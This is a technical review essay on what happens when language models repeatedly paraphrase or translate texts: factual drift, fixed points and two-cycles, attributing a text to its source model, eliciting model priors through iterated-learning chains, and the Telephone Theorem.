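Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times, with an instruction to preserve all of the original meaning. Similarity to the original wording fell quickly, as expected with rephrasing. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by round 100. Llama lost the least accuracy of the models tested, and chains that mixed Llama, Mistral and Google's small Gemma model lost the most.

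Rephrasing may distort facts more than translation through French does because it requires new wording in every round, and each change can alter the meaning.

In the temperature test, Llama translated 30 news articles into French and back repeatedly at five temperatures. With the temperature close to zero, factual accuracy dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then held steady. A fixed point would produce this plateau, since a text that no longer changes cannot lose more facts. At temperature 1, accuracy was still falling when the test ended.

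After 100 round trips near temperature zero, one article still reported that UEFA had fined the football associations of England and Ireland after crowds booed the national anthems before a match. At 0.5, UEFA had "sanctioned" them because someone had "insulted" the anthems. At 0.75, the text described the anthems themselves as offensive, and at 1 it mentioned only "incidents" before the match. A prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details also preserved more facts than the standard one.

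### When stable wording preserves content

A fixed point prevents further loss, but the text may already be wrong by then. In *How Good Is Your Translator?*, Lipton (2012) proposed judging translation software by whether a sentence survives repeated round trips and how many trips it takes to stop changing. In Lipton's trials with the Google Translate of the time, every sentence soon reached a fixed point. One mentioned the proof of "a hard theorem". Repeated round trips through German changed this to "a hard set", then "a harsh sentence" and finally "a severe punishment", which was the fixed point. The German word *Satz* can mean a theorem, a set or a sentence, which probably explains how "theorem" became "sentence".

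Readers of Lipton's post pointed out that a bad translator can also pass the test. If a program replaces each word with a fixed counterpart in the other language, every sentence comes back intact after one round trip, even if the translation is garbled. The polite German form of "you" becomes plain "you" in English and may come back as the informal form, so a correct translation can fail.

τ has a similar blind spot. The formula Wang and colleagues use starts by comparing the third generated text with the first, so the original text is never part of the calculation. A model could drop half the facts in its first paraphrase, alternate perfectly from then on and score 1.

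A steady factual score can also mislead. In the chains through four languages, the score had already fallen to 0.054 by round 10 and ended at 0.04. It barely changed over those 90 rounds because almost no factual content was left to lose.

Laban and colleagues measured content more directly, with a separate scoring program for each of 52 types of document. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot even though only one character changes, while changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score. Each round trip was an edit followed by its reversal, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category and then merging them.

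When GPT-5.4 repeated the same edit and reversal ten times, its score fell by 6 points out of 100 on the first round trip and only about 7 more over the next nine. Laban and colleagues describe this as settling into a stable but imperfect cycle. When the edits varied, the score fell to 66.9 after ten round trips. In a longer run, it was below 60 after fifty and still falling. A document is a fixed point of a single repeated edit if that round trip leaves it unchanged, but when the edits vary, every round trip must leave it unchanged, and any of them can introduce a new error.

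The losses were also sudden. In the main experiment, about 80% of GPT-5.4's total loss came from single round trips that each lost at least 10 points, and between these the documents often came back nearly intact. A few stable rounds are therefore weak evidence that the content will stay intact, unless the step is deterministic and the text has repeated exactly.

Stable wording and stable content occur together most reliably when the same step repeats with little randomness and the first few rounds lose little content, as in the French translations near temperature zero. A chain can also lose content before its wording settles, as happened with the hard theorem. Wording can also keep changing while the content stays the same. For example, Elizabeth's "mixture" of emotions can become a "mix" and change back any number of times without altering the sentence's meaning.

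## Whether different models arrive at the same wording

Each rewrite depends on the model, so different models may have different endpoints. Starting from the same text, two models could settle on the same wording or on wordings that have little in common. Wang and colleagues suggest that many models move towards a shared optimum, whereas Geng and colleagues describe attractors specific to each model.

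The most direct test is to run one chain per model from the same text and compare the endpoints. The greedy chains about the prologue do this for one sentence. Llama started on Qwen's two-cycle but left it immediately and never returned, so that cycle is not an attractor for Llama. One sentence is too few to estimate how often two models agree.

### Alternating between models

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B take turns paraphrasing within a single chain. Texts two rounds apart still resembled each other, although different models had usually written them, so one model must often have restored wording that another had used. If the order was fixed and each model had imposed its own wording, the resemblance should have been strongest between texts four rounds apart, because the same model would have written both.

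Wang and colleagues conclude that the models share a basin of attraction. But a mixed chain can settle into a perfect two-cycle even if the models' own endpoints have no text in common. The invented example below shows this with two models and four texts.

| Text given to the model | Model 1 returns | Model 2 returns |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | D | A |
| C | B | A |
| D | B | A |

Starting from text A, model 1 on its own produces A, B, D, B, D and so on, while model 2 on its own produces A, C, A, C. If they take turns, starting with model 1, the chain is A, B, A, B. This mixed chain also alternates between two texts, but they are neither model 1's pair (B and D) nor model 2's (A and C), because each model rewrites the other's output before the other can settle into its own pair.

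The same problem affects the experiment in which Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash for 50 rounds, starting from the book summaries. Some sentences recurred word for word, but one model wrote all the odd-numbered texts and the other wrote all the even-numbered ones. A sentence that recurs only in odd-numbered texts therefore comes from the same model each time, like B in the example, and only a sentence that appears in both odd- and even-numbered texts would be evidence that the models share wording. The count of distinct sentences does not separate these cases, but anyone with the texts could easily do so.

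### Predictability to another model

The other evidence for a shared optimum is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Wang and colleagues used Llama3-8B to calculate the perplexity of each paraphrase, given the previous one, in chains that other models had written, and found that it fell from round to round. They infer that the attractors reflect "a more general statistical optimum" and do not depend on one model's parameters.

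A simpler explanation is that copied words are easy to predict. After the first paraphrase, the models mostly swap synonyms, so much of each new text is copied from the previous one, which Llama is given as context. Suppose Llama gives every copied token a probability of 98% and every changed token a probability of 10%. If half the tokens change, the perplexity is about 3.2. If only a fifth change, it is about 1.6. The perplexity halves even though the changed tokens are no easier to predict.

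To rule this out, a researcher could calculate perplexity for the changed words alone, or compare the probabilities Llama assigns to the other model's paraphrase and to its own. Nearly equal probabilities would support a shared preference. Even then, the two models could end at different texts, because a sentence usually has several wordings to which any model would assign high probability.

### Recognising a model by how little it changes a text

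An earlier line of research depends on models having different endpoints. In *Generative Models are Self-Watermarked*, Desu, He and colleagues (2024) wanted to identify a text's source model without adding a hidden mark to the text. They assumed that a model would change its own output less than it would change text from another source.

Their test gives a text x to two models. Let M(x) be the rewrite by the model that supposedly wrote x, R(x) the rewrite by a rival, and D the distance between two texts. The test calculates

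r = D(R(x), x) / D(M(x), x)

and attributes the text to M if r is greater than 1 + δ, where δ is a safety margin. Desu and colleagues mostly used a margin of 0.05, so the rival had to change the text at least 5% more. If M changes the text by 0.10 and R by 0.20, for example, r is 2 and the text passes.

In most of the text experiments, the models rewrote texts by translating them from English into French and back. Two of the models, M2M and mBART, were translation systems, and the other two were GPT-3.5 and a language model from Cohere. The table gives the results in per cent for texts from the first and fifth iterations. Distance is based on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

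| Text written by | Rival: M2M | Rival: mBART | Rival: Cohere | Rival: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M | – | 94 → 94 | 99 → 98 | 93 → 95 |
| mBART | 85 → 91 | – | 100 → 100 | 89 → 88 |
| Cohere | 60 → 71 | 63 → 83 | – | 65 → 69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 → 90 | 90 → 94 | 99 → 95 | – |

These figures, which Desu and colleagues call precision, are probably the shares of texts that passed the test. A larger margin makes the test stricter, which tends to raise precision in the usual sense, but these figures fall.

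The Cohere results show a weakness in the test, since a model that barely changes anything would look like the author of every text. Almost every text passed when Cohere's model was the rival, but only about 60% to 65% of Cohere's own first-iteration texts did, because Cohere's model rewrites every text heavily, including its own.

Differences in how heavily the models rewrite cannot explain all of the results, because each model changes its own wording less than its general habits would predict. If the amount a model changes a text did not depend on who wrote it, and M2M changed 99% of texts less than Cohere's model did, then Cohere's model could change at most 1% of texts less than M2M did. The two percentages for any pair of models would therefore add up to no more than 100. In the first iteration, they add up to between 159 and 180 for all six pairs.

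Repeated rewriting was supposed to strengthen this signal, and from the first iteration to the fifth the figure rose in seven of the twelve comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two. The largest gains were for Cohere's texts. In comparisons without Cohere, the changes ranged from −1 to +6 points. Each figure is based on at most 200 sentences, so its standard error is about two or three points. The signal may well grow for the other models too, but most of it was already present in the first iteration.

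Prompted paraphrasing gave weaker results. With GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Zephyr and Mistral, between 69% and 84% of texts passed after five rounds. One possible reason is that a paraphrasing model keeps changing its text even after it has settled. In a two-cycle, it alternates between two texts that get no closer to each other, so M(x) can be far from x even when x belongs to the model's own cycle. A better test for paraphrasing would have each model rewrite x twice and measure the distance between x and the second rewrite.

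The weakest separation was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which come from the same company. When GPT-3.5 had written the text and GPT-4 was the comparison model, only 51% passed in the first iteration and 55% in the fifth. With the roles reversed, the figures were 77% and 83%. GPT-4 changed GPT-3.5's texts about as little as GPT-3.5 did, while GPT-3.5 changed GPT-4's texts more than GPT-4 did. Desu and colleagues suggest that the two models share aspects of their architecture and training data. The weak separation is the best evidence in their results that different models can end up at similar wording, although part of the asymmetry could come from GPT-4 rewriting more lightly.

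In a test with images, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images and redrew them up to five times, and a related model, SDXL 1.0, then redrew the results. Afterwards, how much each model changed the images when redrawing them no longer showed which of the two had made the originals, although a third model still changed them more than either did. If text behaves the same way, a chain of paraphrases by different models carries traces of several of them and is a poor guide to the wording any one model would settle on.

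*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that models can reliably recognise their own output, even where few continuations are plausible, as in a chain that has settled. However, the reported accuracy of over 98% is for text with a signal added by altering the model's internal activity during generation, so it does not measure how recognisable ordinary wording is.

### What a contraction would imply

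Desu and colleagues base their method on the Banach fixed-point theorem, which is about contractions. A map f is a contraction if there is a number L below 1 such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ L · D(x, y).

If x and y are consecutive texts in a chain, the next change is at most L times as large as the last one. With L = 0.5 and a first change of 0.4, the change five rounds later is at most 0.0125. The model changes its own text less and less, and the attribution test relies on this.

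But the theorem also implies that f has only one fixed point. If x and y are both fixed points, applying f leaves the distance between them unchanged. A contraction shrinks every nonzero distance, so x and y must be the same text. Two-cycles are also impossible, because swapping A and B leaves the distance between them unchanged. If paraphrasing were a contraction over all texts, a sentence about a prologue and a sentence about the Senate would end up as the same sentence, and no chain would alternate between two texts.

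If distance is the number of single-character edits between two texts, the only contraction over all strings is a model that always gives the same output. If two texts are one edit apart, a contraction must give outputs less than one edit apart. Edit distance is a whole number, so those outputs are identical. A series of single edits can turn any text into any other, so every text must have the same output.

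The chains that Desu and colleagues print show that their models are not contractions over all texts. M2M returned its version of one sentence unchanged in four successive round trips, and its version of another in three. Desu and colleagues do not estimate L for text. For images, they report average values between 0.94 and 0.98 with a measure of visual similarity, and about 1 with ordinary pixel distance. An average below 1 does not establish a contraction, because the inequality has to hold for every pair. Their printed formula for the estimate also inverts the ratio, dividing the distance before rewriting by the distance after it, so values below 1 would mean that the images had moved apart.

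Paraphrasing could still be a contraction locally. If the rewriting step turned every wording of a given sentence into another wording of it and brought these wordings closer together, that sentence would have one fixed point, and other sentences would have their own. For a two-cycle, two rewriting steps taken together would have to bring wordings closer together within a small region around each of the two texts. The contraction mapping theorem would then explain why nearby wordings end at the same fixed point or cycle, if they do.

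Local contraction would also show how close the endpoints of two similar models must be. Suppose model f contracts with factor L, and its rewrite of any text in the region differs from model g's rewrite by at most ε. Let x be the fixed point of f and y a fixed point of g. By the triangle inequality,

D(x, y) ≤ D(f(x), f(y)) + D(f(y), g(y)) ≤ L · D(x, y) + ε,

so D(x, y) is at most ε/(1 − L). If the two models' rewrites differ by up to 0.1 and L is 0.5, their fixed points are at most 0.2 apart. If L is 0.9, the limit is 1, which for normalised edit distance rules out nothing. Small differences in single rewrites can therefore build up to large differences between endpoints when the contraction is weak.

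### What models share in a single response

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) uses sentence embeddings to compare how people and several language models revise essays in a single pass. The models' revisions changed the essays more than people's did and mostly in a common direction, while people's revisions varied more in direction. In a related comparison, essays written entirely by models formed a tight cluster in a region of the embedding space that contained no human essays.

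Texts can move in the same direction without getting closer together. If a model adds the same vector to the embedding of every text, all the changes are parallel and the distances between texts stay the same. If it instead moves every embedding 30% of the way towards a common point, the distances shrink by 30% with each revision, and repeated revision would eventually bring the texts together. The changes look nearly parallel in this case too when the common point is well outside the region where the texts begin. The tight cluster of model-written essays fits movement towards a common point better, but those essays did not come from repeated revision.

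The picture may also exaggerate how parallel the changes are. The map of the essays uses t-SNE, which reduces embeddings to two dimensions. It is designed to keep similar texts together, but it does not preserve directions. If the arrows for the revisions come from the same kind of map, the researchers would need to check the angles between them in the original embeddings.

Embedding similarity is also a poor measure of similarity in exact wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu and Hu, 2026) compared responses from 18 models on 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, syntax, structure and style. It found that models expressed similar content in different words. The models had similar broad linguistic profiles, but each kept its own vocabulary and ways of structuring a response. Embedding similarity correlated only weakly (0.14) with people's judgements of similarity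 in form, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Its correlation with judgements of meaning was 0.417, and a method that matched individual sentences reached 0.606.

These results matter for paraphrase chains because paraphrasing keeps the meaning roughly constant and mainly changes the wording, which is where the models differ. Similar embeddings would therefore not be evidence that two models reach the same text or the same two-cycle.

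Qiu and Hu also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly, and responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22. If the same trend holds for paraphrasing, newer models should be easier to tell apart by their wording than the models Desu and colleagues tested. Each model's own chains would also be more repetitive, but the endpoints of different models would be no closer together.

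### Similar changes, different endpoints

Desu and colleagues print chains from five models that start from the same sentences, which makes it possible to compare both the changes and the results. One sentence asks students to "suggest a heuristic to evaluate the utility of a given board configuration". Another mentions the "ethical coping ability" of Chinese language-processing techniques. After five round trips through French, the models had these phrases in their place:

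| Model | "heuristic" | "utility" | "board configuration" | "coping ability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M | heurist | usefulness | table configuration | treatment capacity |
| mBART | mouse kit | usefulness | table configuration | adaptation capacity |
| Cohere | algorithm | utility | configuration of assistance plans | brushing capacity |
| GPT-3.5 | heuristic | usefulness | board configuration | adaptability |
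| GPT-4 | heuristic | usefulness | board configuration | management capacity |

Four of the five models replaced "utility" with "usefulness" and "ethics domain" with "field of ethics", and both translation systems changed "board" to "table". These changes may come partly from French, since every model had to translate through it. But no two models produced the same version of either sentence, and each ended with a different phrase for "coping ability".

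The two OpenAI models came closest to the same wording. Their versions of the first sentence differ only in whether even numbers "might work better in the future" or "may work better later". GPT-3.5 also switched between "usefulness" and "utility" within its own chain, so the difference between two models can be as small as the variation within one model's chain. The more distant endpoints, such as the mouse kit and the algorithm, are mostly translation errors. Stronger models might therefore end closer together simply because they would make fewer of these errors.

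Models can change a text in similar ways and still finish with different wording. They may replace the same unusual word with different common ones, or agree on most of a sentence and differ in one phrase. Wang and colleagues' idea of a general optimum is plausible if it means a shared tendency towards predictable wording, but their experiments do not show that different models reach the same texts or cycles.

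A larger comparison could use the chains that Geng and colleagues already generated by running four models with greedy decoding from the same 450 sentences. There are six pairs of models for each sentence, which gives 2,700 comparisons. Because many endpoints are cycles, a researcher would need to compare every text in one model's cycle with every text in the other's and take the smallest distance. Comparing this with the distance between the two models' first paraphrases, a useful baseline, would show whether repeated rewriting brings the models' wording closer together or moves it further apart.

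## Whether the endpoints reveal a model's prior

If models tend to settle on wordings of their own, an endpoint might reveal what a model expected before it read the text. Psychologists have long used chains of people to infer people's expectations. The method is based on a theorem by Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They studied chains in which each learner learns a language from the previous learner's speech, and proved that under certain conditions the long-run result depends only on the learners' expectations.

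The theorem describes these expectations as a prior, which is the probability that a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. The posterior is the probability that the learner gives it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d).

Here P(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, P(h|d) is its posterior probability given the data d, and P(d|h) is the chance of seeing d if h is true. P(d) is the average of that chance over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior.

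In the chain, each learner sees data from the previous learner and samples a hypothesis from the posterior. It then uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. All the learners have the same prior.

### Why the chain ends at the prior

Suppose a learner draws a hypothesis from the prior and uses it to produce data d. Given d, the probability that the learner held hypothesis h is the posterior P(h|d). The next learner draws from this same posterior, so its hypothesis has the same distribution as the first learner's, which is the prior. The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain.

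The chain must also reach this distribution from other starting points, which requires that it can get from any hypothesis to any other and is not locked into a regular cycle. The starting data then have less influence with every round, while the prior affects every learner's choice.

An example with two languages illustrates the theorem. Speakers of language 1 say "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time, while speakers of language 2 do the reverse. Each learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for language 1 and 0.3 for language 2, then hears one word. After hearing "A", the learner gives language 1 a posterior probability of 0.63/0.66, or 0.955. After hearing "B", that probability is 0.07/0.34, or 0.206.

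The next learner therefore adopts language 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.880 if the last speaker used language 1, and with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.281 if the last speaker used language 2. The long-run share of language 1 is 0.281/(0.281 + 0.120) = 0.70, which equals its prior probability.

### When learners choose the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis. In the example, a learner who hears "A" then always adopts language 1, and one who hears "B" always adopts language 2. Whichever language the previous learner adopted, the next learner adopts the other one 10% of the time, so each language has a long-run share of 0.50. Any prior for language 1 between 0.5 and 0.9 would give the same result, so we can infer almost nothing about the prior from the share.

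With noisier data, the prior has too much influence. If words match the speaker's language only 65% of the time, a learner who hears "B" still gives language 1 a posterior probability of 0.56, so every learner chooses language 1. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) showed in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universal features of language.

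The table shows the long-run share of language 1 under three ways for the learner to choose between the languages. The middle column applies a temperature of 0.7 to that choice.

| Words that match the language | Sampling from the posterior | Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Most probable hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1 |

Keeping the most probable of ten samples, as Wang and colleagues did with paraphrases, would give almost the same shares as the last column. If speakers always said the most probable word, as they would under greedy decoding, and learners always chose the most probable language, no learner would misidentify the language in the 90% case, and the first speaker's language would last forever.

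### Priors elicited from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4. In the test on human lifespans, they told the model a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and the next prompt gave the model only that age. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds each at temperature 1.

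The random choice of age matters because it lets the previous answer affect the next one only through a noisy clue. The experimenters also knew exactly how the clue depended on the answer. A paraphrase chain instead passes on the model's whole output.

Zhu and Griffiths used similar chains for five other everyday quantities, including film takings, the length of poems and the reigns of pharaohs. The most common predictions matched those from earlier chains of people. The overall shape of the distribution differed for pharaohs' reigns, because people overestimate their length and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths compared the distributions by eye because the human data were available only as published figures.

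They had a stronger test for judgements of cause and effect. They first elicited a prior for how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, then used it to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. It predicted them only a little better than a uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely. When the protein turned the gene on, the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.86 with the elicited prior and 0.85 with the uniform one. When it turned the gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error.

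The chains also gave median dates for events whose dates are unknown: 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. A companion paper, *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024), reports that chains of model judgements could recover human-like representations more efficiently than asking the model directly for examples.

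### A false prior for coin flips

In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. The next ten flips came from a simulated coin with the predicted share of heads. The predictions gradually moved towards 0 or 100, similar to the results from people. If these endpoints reveal GPT-4's prior, it assigns most of the probability to coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails.

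Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and repeats the observed share of heads, predicting 60 in 100 flips after seeing 6 in 10. The next ten flips will vary by chance, and the model will copy that result too. Once a chain reaches 0 or 10 heads it can never leave, so every chain eventually reaches one of these extremes. A chain that starts with 6 heads has a 60% chance of ending at 10.

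This explanation also fits the gradual movement. If p is the share of heads, the average of p(1 − p) falls by a tenth each round, so after 12 rounds it is about 28% of its starting value. Most chains would then be close to an extreme, but some would still be in the middle.

Cui and Yu proposed starting chains from different values and comparing where they end. If the final distribution depends on the starting value, it is not a prior. GPT-4o-mini failed this test, and its results closely followed the copying rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed, but their predictions centred on an even split rather than the extremes. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so it is unclear whether copying explains its results. On life expectancy, each model they tested reached a similar distribution from every starting value.

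Passing the test does not show that the endpoint matches the model's prior. GPT-4o ended at all heads from every start because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left only one extreme where a chain could get stuck. Cui and Yu attribute this outcome to the procedure rather than to a belief about coins. In the two-language example, learners who choose the most probable language also pass the test. The share approaches 0.50 from either start, even though the prior is 0.70.

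The date for superhuman AI could also come from a simple rule. In each round, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 a year for human-level AI, chosen at random between 2024 and its last prediction for superhuman AI. If the model always added nine or ten years, the chains would settle at a median of about 2042 wherever they started. The result would then depend on an assumed gap between the two milestones and on the experimenters' lower limit of 2024.

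### Whether language models behave like Bayesian learners

Zhu and Griffiths state their main assumption, that the model's answers are approximately random draws from a posterior. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether a model's predictions stay the same on average as it continues a sequence with its own samples, as a Bayesian learner's would. For example, if a Bayesian learner gives heads a probability of 70%, then imagines the next flip and updates on it, the average new prediction is still 70%. Falck and colleagues found violations of this rule and concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian.

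*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. As models saw more coin flips, they broadly updated their predictions as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor priors. The theorem requires such updating, but this result does not show that the theorem applies to paraphrasing, where the model receives a complete text rather than a series of observations.

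A chain can also have a stable long-run distribution when the model has no consistent prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) described a cat by its age, breed, coat and hours of sleep, then repeatedly had a model replace one of these given the others. The model's probabilities for coat given breed may be inconsistent with its probabilities for breed given coat, so that no single distribution over cats produces both. The chain's long-run distribution is then a compromise between the model's inconsistent answers.

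Choi and colleagues prove that the compromise equals the model's own distribution if the order of the facts in the prompt makes no difference, a condition they say does not generally hold. They also had models generate numbers that were supposed to be uniformly distributed. The chains largely corrected the uneven results of a base model, but a version trained to follow instructions remained biased. The paraphrasing experiments use models trained to follow instructions.

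Narrowing along a chain is not evidence of Bayesian inference either. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites earlier research in which learners trained by gradual error correction showed similar dynamics, because they too learned imperfectly and imperfectly reproduced what they had learned.

The newest of these methods, from Cheng, Griffiths and Snell's *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), doesn't use a chain. It takes the probabilities of possible answers directly from the model. It treats the log odds between two answers as the sum of a fixed preference, the evidence in the prompt and noise, and estimates the preference. In one test, models were given random letters and asked how far each had moved through the alphabet. All the answers were equally justified, but each model had its own clearly uneven preferences.

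Griffiths, who co-authored the 2007 theorem, and the other two researchers do not assume that the model is Bayesian. They describe the inferred prior as a summary of the model's behaviour rather than an object stored in it.

### How a paraphrase chain departs from the theorem

We can apply the theorem to paraphrasing by treating each text as data and its meaning as the hypothesis. The model reads a text, infers a meaning and writes a new text that expresses it. In the long run, the meanings should follow the model's prior over meanings, and the texts should be those the model would write for meanings drawn from that prior.

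The more closely a model follows the instruction to preserve meaning, the less the meanings of its paraphrases can reveal about its prior in any realistic experiment. If it follows the instruction perfectly, the chain never leaves its starting meaning, and if it follows it almost perfectly, the influence of that meaning fades very slowly. In the two-language example, each round leaves about 60% of the starting language's influence, so less than 1% remains after ten rounds. If the words matched the language 99.9% of the time, 79% would remain after 50 rounds and 9% after 500.

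A chain could still reveal a prior over wordings of one meaning. If the meaning stayed fixed and the model's choice of words depended only on that meaning, every round would be a new draw from the same distribution, and neighbouring texts would be as alike as texts ten rounds apart. But real chains alternate between wordings, so each text also depends on the wording of the one before it.

Strict two-cycles conflict with the theorem more directly. In a chain of Bayesian learners who sample, the chance that text d comes up again in the very next round is

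Σ P(h|d) P(d|h) = P(d) × Σ P(h|d)² / P(h),

where the sums run over all hypotheses. The last sum is always at least 1, so this chance is at least P(d), the text's long-run share. The reason is that a text makes the hypotheses that favour it more probable. In the two-language example, "A" makes up 66% of all words in the long run but 86% of the words that come straight after an "A".

In a two-cycle, each text appears in half of the rounds but never immediately follows itself. Such a chain can't be sampling from a prior as the theorem requires. Detailed balance doesn't rule out two-cycles, because a strict two-cycle satisfies it when both texts have equal weight.

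For sampled chains, a researcher could compare each frequent sentence's share of the rounds with how often it immediately repeats. If common sentences repeated less often than their share, the sampling account would fail for these chains too. Lower repetition is likely because the model is instructed to change the wording. The comparison would need chains long enough for sentence frequencies to stabilise, and the frequencies in the 500-round chains had not clearly done so.

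The theorem also assumes that learners know how the previous learner produced the data. A model in a paraphrase chain does not meet this assumption because it cannot distinguish phrases added in earlier rounds from the original content.

### Preferences for wording and beliefs about the world

Even a valid prior over wordings would not show what a model believes. Suppose a chain starts with "He died at the age of 74" and settles on "He passed away at 74". The endpoint might show that the model prefers "passed away" to "died". It would not show how long the model expects people to live, because a correct paraphrase must keep the number. In the lifespan chains, the number could change, and the model's expectations could affect it.

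Changes in content are not necessarily evidence of belief either. When GPT-3.5 rephrased the Vietnam veteran's angry message 50 times, the message became polite. This probably reflects a preference for polite writing rather than an expectation that angry veterans are polite. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) similarly describes repeated use of model output as a process that slowly adapts content to the preferences of models.

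Griffiths and Kalish caution against treating a prior as a belief. They describe it as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. That amount can also depend on limited memory or on the learning method. A language model's prior over wordings could similarly combine the effects of phrase frequency in its training data, later training in style, and the wording of the prompt.

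### What a chain would need

*Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) has the closest existing example of a chain that samples a prior over sentences. The researchers repeatedly hid one randomly chosen token of a sentence and sampled a replacement from BERT. "Food was running short" could become "time was running short" and then "time was running out". Nothing required the meaning to stay the same, so a chain could move between unrelated sentences.

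The researchers took several precautions that the paraphrasing experiments lack. They checked that chains started from 20 different sentences mixed, discarded the first 1,000 epochs (an epoch is a series of single-token updates), and kept only one sentence in every 500 epochs after that. They also gave each chain a small chance of restarting from an empty sentence, because without restarts some chains repeated one sentence for 5,000 epochs. A phrase like "Papua New Guinea" is hard to leave by changing one word at a time.

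They also checked the result independently by comparing word frequencies. In 5,000 sampled sentences, the ranking of words by frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training texts. This is good evidence that the chains sampled something close to what BERT had learned about language, though the sampled sentences had somewhat too many nouns and too few verbs.

A paraphrase chain would need similar changes before its endpoints could count as a prior over wordings. The prompt would have to let the model return a sentence unchanged. The experimenter would have to draw a single sample at temperature 1, without a top-p cutoff or a choice among candidates. Between rounds, the experimenter would also have to remove some of the wording by a known procedure, such as hiding random words for the model to restore, so that phrases did not survive only because the model copied them.

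For the endpoints to reveal a model's prior over wordings, chains that start from many different wordings of the same content would have to reach the same distribution, and that distribution would have to predict something outside the chain. One way to check this with an open model would be to give it the content as a bare list of facts and calculate the probability it assigns to each wording. To elicit the model's beliefs about the world, the experimenter would also have to hide the facts, and the model would no longer be paraphrasing.

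## Whether what survives is the model's notion of meaning

If a paraphrase chain removes differences in wording and keeps differences in content, then two texts whose chains reach the same attractor differ only in what the model treats as wording. Each basin of attraction would then be a set of texts that the model treats as having the same meaning, and an experimenter could identify these sets by seeing which chains merge.

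In discussing single paraphrases, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) argues that a model which can express a meaning in many forms must represent that meaning to some extent. Wang and colleagues also found that models with stronger two-cycles tended to stay closer to the original meaning, and they suggest that the attractors preserve a text's core content. But a model that changes only a few words per round would show strong two-cycles and stay close to the original meaning regardless of what it represents.

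With greedy decoding, every text belongs to exactly one basin, so the basins sort texts into classes. Some of these classes match what readers would expect. Llama's greedy chain put "We begin with a prologue." and "The narrative begins with a prologue." in the same basin, and most readers would say they mean the same thing. But in Lipton's round trips through German, a sentence about "a hard theorem" ended as one about "a severe punishment". The final sentence was a fixed point, so both sentences lie in its basin. We would not conclude from this that Google Translate treats theorems and punishments as equivalent. It made a series of small errors, and the basin contains every text along the way.

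The same problem can arise without any clear error. "A few" can often replace "several", and "several" can sometimes replace "many", but "a few" does not mean "many". Similarity of meaning is not transitive, but being in the same basin is, so either all three phrases fall in one basin or two that a reader would accept as paraphrases fall in different ones.

### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth published the Telephone Theorem on the forum LessWrong. It describes the information that survives a long chain of messages, and is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the messages are M(1), M(2), M(3) and so on, and each depends only on the one before. All the information M(n) contains about the first message is captured by the conditional distribution P(M(1) | M(n)), which gives the probability of each possible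 first message once M(n) is known. *Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Chan and Jenner, 2023) gives a formal proof that this distribution converges as n grows. In the limit, passing the message on once more loses no further information about the first message.

The proof relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one message reveals about another. The information that M(n) carries about M(1) cannot rise along the chain, because later players hear only the latest message. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, after which each further step loses almost nothing.

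Wentworth describes the surviving information in terms of constraints between neighbouring messages. For example, if every player garbles the words but keeps the length of the message exactly, the length survives. Information that each player passes on with a little noise usually disappears eventually, but it can survive if it is spread over many noisy copies, because the errors average out.

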